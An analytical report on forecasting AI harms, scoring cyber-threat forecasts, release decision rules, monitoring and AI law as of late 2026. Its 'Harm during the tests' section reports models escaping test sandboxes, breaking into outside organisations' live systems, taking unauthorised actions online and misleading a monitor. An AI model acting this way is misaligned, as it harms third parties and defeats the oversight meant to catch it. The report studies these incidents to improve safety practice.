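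An increase in attacks became visible only in the autumn. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK and the US, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months rather than years. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being discovered.

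Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it said had begun in September. The two November statements can both be true, because AI-assisted attacks can increase sharply without matching a record number of discovered flaws. But the new attacks had already been under way for weeks when experts reported that the expected wave had not arrived. Someone assessing the Five Eyes warning would have judged it unfulfilled on 3 November and largely correct on 24 November.

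*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers, so the rise should not be attributed to Mythos. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack.

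The most prominent of these programs is Artex, which a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that some intrusions using it have gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours, and that it can turn any language model into a hacking tool. An attack with Artex is therefore no evidence of which model the attacker used.

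The public evidence supports different conclusions about each part of this system:

| Model or software | Link to the rise in attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | No public evidence of a link |
| Other commercial models | Some attackers used resold access, but the NCSC did not report to which models |
| Open models | The NCSC names them as one reason for the lower cost of attacks |
| Artex and similar programs | The NCSC and the FBI both report their use in real attacks |

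Anthropic's restriction may have prevented worse attacks, but the defenders' work may also have helped attackers. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its published repair and exploit it on computers whose owners have not installed the repair. Nobody has shown that repairs found with Mythos contributed to the rise in this way.

Timing alone is poor evidence of a cause. The FBI's first warning about Artex, on 13 November, coincided with a series of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the US air traffic authority. Four days later, Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence linked the failures to Artex. Technical problems had caused several of them.

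The NCSC's forecasts can be scored more strictly. Its January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, looked two years ahead. It judged it highly likely that any limited help with advanced hacking would go only to attackers who were already capable, and it assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in AI. Artex, which the FBI says lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, appeared in 2026, several months after the forecast had expired, so it does not prove the forecast wrong.

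A second assessment from May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, was still current:

| Forecast to 2027 | Stated likelihood | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases the number and impact of intrusions, mostly by improving existing methods | Highly likely | Agrees so far |
| Most groups outside the best-equipped states use or adapt commercial and open models | Almost certain | Agrees so far |
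| AI hacking tools reach a wider range of attackers | Highly likely | Agrees so far |
| Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | Depends on what counts |

The NCSC's forecasts have a good record, though the NCSC also supplied much of the evidence for scoring them. It correctly predicted that AI would mostly speed up familiar attacks. But "increases the number" could mean by 5% or by 500%, and a hospital needs to know which to decide how many security staff to hire.

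For attacks by criminals and states, the last forecast still seems correct. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) summarises an FBI notice of 5 December, which reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. But by then models had also carried out attacks without an attacker directing them.

### Harm during the tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. If this counts as a fully automated advanced attack, the NCSC's "unlikely" forecast, taken as 30%, scores 0.49. If only attacks by criminals and states count, and none occurs before the deadline, it scores 0.09. The NCSC wrote about what "cyber threat actors" would do, a term that doesn't fit a developer testing its own model very well.

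Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The testers had asked the models to find hidden information in a fictional network and told them they had no internet access, but an error had left the connection open. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer.

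The harm was real even though customers were not involved. In one incident, a model accessed several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, 15 outside computers ran harmful software that a model had published. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The harm had occurred in January, before that model's release.

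Testing can be riskier than ordinary use because testers often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do at its most capable, as OpenAI and Anthropic both had. According to Virtualization Review (2026), OpenAI had disabled the filters that normally restrict dangerous hacking. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where testers had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a faulty connection, and it took actions online that they had not authorised.

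Anthropic had seen milder versions of this behaviour. In earlier tests, Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' passwords, and Fable 5 had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not lead it to expect misbehaviour this severe. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

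The company's explanation of the incidents changed within weeks. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had reasoned that everything they reached was part of a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had acted recklessly and dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs of this, Mythos 5 usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A scorer who used only the July report would have recorded a badly isolated test environment and missed the fault in the model.

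Anthropic then built a simulation of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures do not predict how often the models would take such actions in use, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise. The models' outputs also expressed a belief that their surroundings were fake, which was true in the simulation.

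Better monitoring would not have caught everything either. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident. It flagged about 50% when the model's written reasoning was removed. The model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation had apparently misled the monitor as well.

### The errors that recur

Wrong timing is the easiest forecasting error to mistake for a false alarm. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were years early, while the biosecurity experts who expected AI to match virologists only after 2030 were years late. Forecasters can make such errors easier to judge by giving probabilities for several dates. A forecast that put the chance of an AI-assisted influence campaign at 5% by the end of 2019 and 60% by the end of 2024 would have been much more informative to OpenAI than a warning that GPT-2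 could be misused.

The form a harm will take is harder to predict, because a more specific warning has more ways to be wrong. The warning "AI will affect elections" is almost certain to come true, because it covers fake phone calls, campaign advertisements and chatbots that give voters the wrong polling date. But an election official cannot prepare for something so broad. A list of separate harms, each with its own probability, would be more useful, even if several never happened.

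Assessors also tend to imagine the wrong user. OpenAI's safety tests in 2025 focused on people who wanted to do harm, but the flattering update endangered ordinary people asking for advice. The security testers who set the models to work in the summer of 2026 also meant no harm, and they believed the targets were fictional.

Sometimes developers had no test for a failure. Sycophancy was a known fault, but no release test covered it, and calculator hacking reached ChatGPT's users before anyone had looked for it. A missing test is the easiest error to correct afterwards. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after withdrawing its update, and Anthropic made three scenarios based on the 2026 incidents a standard part of its testing. However, each new test covers a failure that has already happened, and Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

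## How should release decisions be made while evidence is missing?

A developer that lacks evidence should usually take the smallest step that will produce some, as long as it can undo that step. It should first write down what it expects to happen and which results would make it stop. This approach resembles Collingridge's remedy of choosing technologies that people can still correct, but it doesn't work for every kind of harm.

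### Three decision rules

Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $50 million but has a 10% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, which would do $1 billion of damage. The developer could release it to everyone, release it only to vetted users, or keep it back. Vetted users would gain $15 million, and a flaw would do $40 million of damage among them. The table gives the net result of each option in millions of dollars, with the average for three different probabilities of a flaw:

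| Option | No flaw | Flaw | Average if the chance of a flaw is 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 50 | −950 | 40 | −50 | −250 |
| Release to vetted users | 15 | −25 | 14.6 | 11 | 3 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the expected-value rule, the developer picks the option with the highest average outcome. If the chance of disaster is 10%, the developer releases the system only to vetted users, and if it is 1%, to everyone. The rule accounts for how likely the disaster is, but it requires an estimate of that probability. Expert estimates can vary too much to settle the decision, as they did for the risk of an epidemic.

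A developer that guards against the worst case picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Here it would withhold the model, and it wouldn't need to estimate any probabilities to decide. But almost any release could conceivably end in disaster, so the rule would block nearly all of them. Withholding a model can also have a terrible worst case. If defenders could have used the model to prevent a $2 billion cyberattack, the same rule favours release. The rule's answer therefore depends on which disasters the assessor has thought of.

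The EU's Code of Practice contains a milder form of precaution. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the Code recognise that precaution is important where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. They agree to consider where trends in research and adoption are leading, as well as harms that have already occurred.

Under the third rule, the developer looks for an option that performs acceptably across many scenarios. Release to vetted users makes money on average at probabilities of 1%, 10% and 30%, though at 1% it earns much less than full release. A developer that doesn't trust any single probability may accept the lower earnings. But someone still has to choose the range of probabilities and decide what counts as acceptable. The range matters because at 40%, even release to vetted users loses money on average.

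### What a pilot is worth

Now suppose the developer can run a $5 million pilot that reveals whether the model has the flaw. If there is no flaw, which happens 90% of the time, the developer releases the model to everyone and gains $50 million. If there is a flaw, the developer keeps the model back and gains nothing. In millions of dollars, the pilot is worth 0.9 × 50 − 5 = 40, compared with −50 for immediate release and 0 for no release. If the only alternative were to keep the model back, the pilot would be worth running at any price below $45 million.

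Real pilots miss some flaws. If this one detects a flaw only 80% of the time, there is a 2% chance that the developer releases a flawed model and ends up with −950. The value of the pilot then drops to 45 − 19 − 5 = 21. The pilot has to detect at least 58% of flaws to be better than withholding the model.

A pilot can also cause the disaster it was meant to reveal, if the harm is irreversible and a small release is enough to trigger it. The pilot is then worth 45 − 100 − 5 = −60, which is worse than releasing the model without one. A test that lets a model publish self-spreading software on the open internet could have this problem.

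Some harms, such as an industry-wide loss of entry-level jobs, appear only at full scale. A pilot cannot detect these harms, so it gives a clean result whether or not the problem exists. A developer that trusts the result will release the model and get an average value of −55, which is the value of immediate release minus the value lost by running the pilot.

The result is the same if the harm arrives after the pilot ends. A longer pilot would help, but if each month costs $5 million, nine months use up the entire value of the information. A companion app may take years to make its users lonelier.

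### Staged release and restricted access

Staged release is a series of pilots, each larger than the one before. The rule of three can help set their size. If a model has completed n conversations without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n. At that rate, a next stage of 10n conversations would produce at most about 30 failures on average, compared with six for a stage of 2n. Going from a thousand conversations to a billion takes six tenfold steps or about 20 doublings, so at one week per stage, doubling takes about 14 weeks longer.

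This calculation assumes that each new group of users resembles the last. Early users are often enthusiasts who know how to work around a model's mistakes, and attackers may show up only once anyone can open an account. Staged release produces good evidence on everyday misbehaviour, unexpected uses and how people come to rely on a system, but much weaker evidence on determined attackers and slow harms.

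A developer that restricts access to a chosen group learns what skilled people can do with the model on real work. It may also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Mythos Preview. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that Anthropic also promised to share what it learned with others. But carefully chosen partners behave well, so their use of the model provides little evidence of what criminals would do with the same access.

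Both approaches depend on the developer being able to reverse a release. It loses that ability once it publishes the weights (the files that make up the model). It cannot delete or update other people's copies or see how they use them, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

Suppose the developer in the example releases the model to everyone on its own servers, notices the flaw after $20 million of damage and shuts the service down. The average value of the release, in millions of dollars, is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 20 = 43. If the developer published the weights instead, the flaw would cause the full $1 billion of damage, and the average value would be −$50 million. Being able to recall the model is therefore worth $93 million. Publishing the weights also has benefits, since outside researchers can study the model closely and users do not depend on one company, but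 here those benefits would have to exceed $93 million to justify it. A developer can get some of the benefits of both approaches by running the model on its own servers first and publishing the weights later, which the Code lists as an example of staged access.

The $93 million figure is based on the assumption that the damage builds up gradually and that somebody notices it. If all the damage happened in the first hour, the developer would gain nothing from being able to recall the model.

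### Thresholds and safety cases

A developer under commercial pressure may find reasons to accept whatever result it gets. One defence is to set capability thresholds in advance, such as "if the model can build a working attack on a well-protected system, we will release it only to vetted users". *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general version in which each level of expected harm has its own safeguards. It suggests, for example, that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

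Most developers set thresholds for capabilities because these are easier to measure than expected harm. Caputo and colleagues point out that such thresholds can miss a model with an uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses. They would estimate harm directly where the data allow it. Cybersecurity is a good candidate because attackers will probably break into weak systems first, so small incidents should give some warning of large ones. For harms that nobody can quantify, Caputo and colleagues recommend defining the levels with detailed scenarios.

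The EU Code also requires developers to leave a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. Suppose a developer will accept a risk of one in 10,000, and its forecasts, like most of those by Jones and colleagues, are usually within a factor of ten of the true value. It should then require an estimate below one in 100,000, though the true risk could still exceed the limit.

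Thresholds set for individual companies do not limit the total risk from all of them. If five developers each release a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%. Caputo and colleagues note that companies mostly set these thresholds themselves, although all of society bears the risk.

A threshold obliges the developer to test at set times and leaves a dated record of the results, though it produces no new evidence about harm. Developers that sign the Code must also estimate when they will reach the next level of risk, and outsiders can later check how accurate those estimates were.

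A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Suppose the main claim is that a model will not enable a serious cyberattack on a hospital. The developer might argue that filters block 99% of requests for help with such an attack, that monitors catch most of the rest within an hour, and that an attacker would need much longer than an hour to succeed. Trials with hired attackers could test all three claims.

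Writing a safety case makes gaps in the argument easier to see. In this example, a reviewer might ask whether the attacker could finish the job with a different model after losing access. It also shows how doubts add up: if four independent claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 81%. Developers usually write their own safety cases, so they have a reason to collect evidence for the conclusion they want. An independent reviewer should try to find flaws in the argument before the release.

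The Model Report that developers write under the Code resembles a safety case. In it, they must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. In the cyberattack example, one such condition might be somebody publishing a reliable way around the filters.

### Monitoring that can prove an estimate wrong

Assessors can learn from a release only if they recorded their expectations beforehand. For an imaginary AI assistant, the record might look like this:

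| Prediction before release | Evidence that would test it | Result that would trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant lies about its work in 10 of every 100,000 responses (90% range 3 to 30) | Weekly samples, with the same grading instructions as before release | More than 100 for two weeks: return to the previous model |
| 5% chance that it contributes to a serious intrusion within six months | Incident reports and investigations by security companies | One confirmed case: restrict hacking-related functions to vetted users |
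| Heavy users do not become lonelier over a year | A survey that follows users and a comparison group | A clear difference between the groups: limit the features that encourage heavy use |

A rate of 25 would be disappointing but still within the range forecast in the first row, while a rate of 60 would mean that the method needs work. The developer can score the 5% forecast only together with many other forecasts.

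The trigger for action should be high enough that chance alone will seldom set it off. Suppose the developer predicts one dangerous failure per million conversations. If people have 30 million conversations in the first month, the developer should expect about 30 failures. If the prediction is right, the chance of 45 or more is less than 1%, so 45 would be a sensible point at which to stop and investigate.

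Incident reports are hard to interpret without usage studies. Twelve reports about a model with a billion conversations suggest a lower incident rate than ten reports about a model with 100 million. Reports also miss harm that nobody notices or connects to AI, and their number may jump after a newspaper story even if the true rate has not changed. Usage studies show how much a system is used, which is needed to estimate a rate, and can reveal that people are using it for something its developer never tested.

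The Code's list of monitoring methods includes user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malicious software. Developers must also give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to or safer than one already assessed as safe. Independent evaluation matters because a developer that makes a forecast and collects the data to score it may be tempted to score it too favorably.

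Withdrawing a model can also disrupt the people who use it. Users objected, for example, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. If a developer announces before release what would lead it to withdraw a model, customers at least have a chance to prepare.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The strictest rules are in the EU. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers who do not follow it must prove compliance another way.

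Before releasing one of the most advanced models, a developer that follows the Code must identify the model's risks, write scenarios, test the model, build risk models and estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must normally give its Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time of release, although the office can allow 15 more working days if the developer immediately provides a shorter version.

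These duties are less demanding than they sound. The Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues note, does not define it. A developer may also give its estimate as a word such as "moderate" instead of a number, which makes the estimate hard to check later.

After release, the developer must monitor the model and usually update its report on its most capable models at least every six months. It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

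The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It soon began using its powers, with the AI Office sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

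The first serious test of these powers concerns the models that broke into outside companies' systems during testing. By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act reaches, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers and could open formal proceedings that month.

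American states have passed narrower laws, mostly about disclosure. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

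New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, whereas the EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual sales would be $600 million.

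Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and has similar disclosure rules. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer followed its published framework, which outsiders cannot tell from reading it.

In June 2026, a federal executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, already had voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI later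 limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so developers and the public cannot tell what result would lead the government to block a model.

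| Rules | Before or at release | After release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code | Scenarios, tests, risk estimate, report to the AI Office | Monitoring, incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Commission enforcing since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Public framework and risk summary | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | In force |
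| New York RAISE Act | Public framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar disclosure rules | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Starts January 2027 |
| US federal framework | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release | No public requirements | Details not public |

### How much evidence should lawmakers demand?

Many of these laws followed a dispute over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that the evidence for a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt policies that are hard to reverse, because a major law based on a poor understanding of the risk might do more harm than good. They wanted more research on marginal risk (how much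 AI adds to the danger from existing technology), more openness from developers, and systems to detect dangerous capabilities and harms early.

Bommasani and colleagues also proposed a blueprint that would apply the logic of capability thresholds to governments, by matching possible findings to policy responses in advance. People who disagree about whether AI will enable large cyberattacks could still agree on what governments should do if it does.

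In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from appearing. Developers hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so lawmakers who rely on existing studies will tend to neglect gradual or unprecedented harms.

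A record with no failures can be misleading too. Casper and colleagues note that the shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it broke up on the tenth. Under the zero-failure bound, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. The comparison is a fair reason to question the motives behind such calls, but both dangers turned out to be real, and false alarms that regulators were right to ignore are less well known. The paper adds that five of the 17 people who signed the 2024 proposal had industry ties that it did not disclose. The proposal should have disclosed them, though they do not show that its argument is wrong.

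Casper and colleagues mainly propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, for example by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such process measures. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States only one. The state laws have since added several more.

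Following process rules also costs money. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules expected them to apply to five to 15 companies. But they warned that the AI Act's threshold, which is based on the amount of computing used in training, could soon cover hundreds of models. Many of these would be far from the most advanced, and their developers would spend money on paperwork that reveals little.

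The release example helps explain why both sides are partly right. Banning the model gives up $50 million of benefits to avoid a possible loss of $1 billion, so it makes sense only if the chance of a flaw is above 5%. A rule that costs $5 million and reveals any flaw in time to prevent the loss makes sense if that chance is above about 0.5%. Lawmakers should therefore demand much stronger evidence for a ban than for a reporting rule. Bommasani and colleagues could accept this, since their standard applies to policies that are hard to reverse and they favour more transparency.

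The disagreement is harder to settle when a harm is irreversible and a reporting rule would reveal it too late. Lawmakers must then choose between imposing a burdensome restriction on weak evidence and risking a harm they cannot undo. A blueprint agreed in advance would help most where a warning sign is likely to appear before the harm. For example, lawmakers could decide now that sellers of synthetic DNA must screen every order if a randomised trial finds that a model doubles novices' success in the laboratory, even if they disagree about whether any model ever will.
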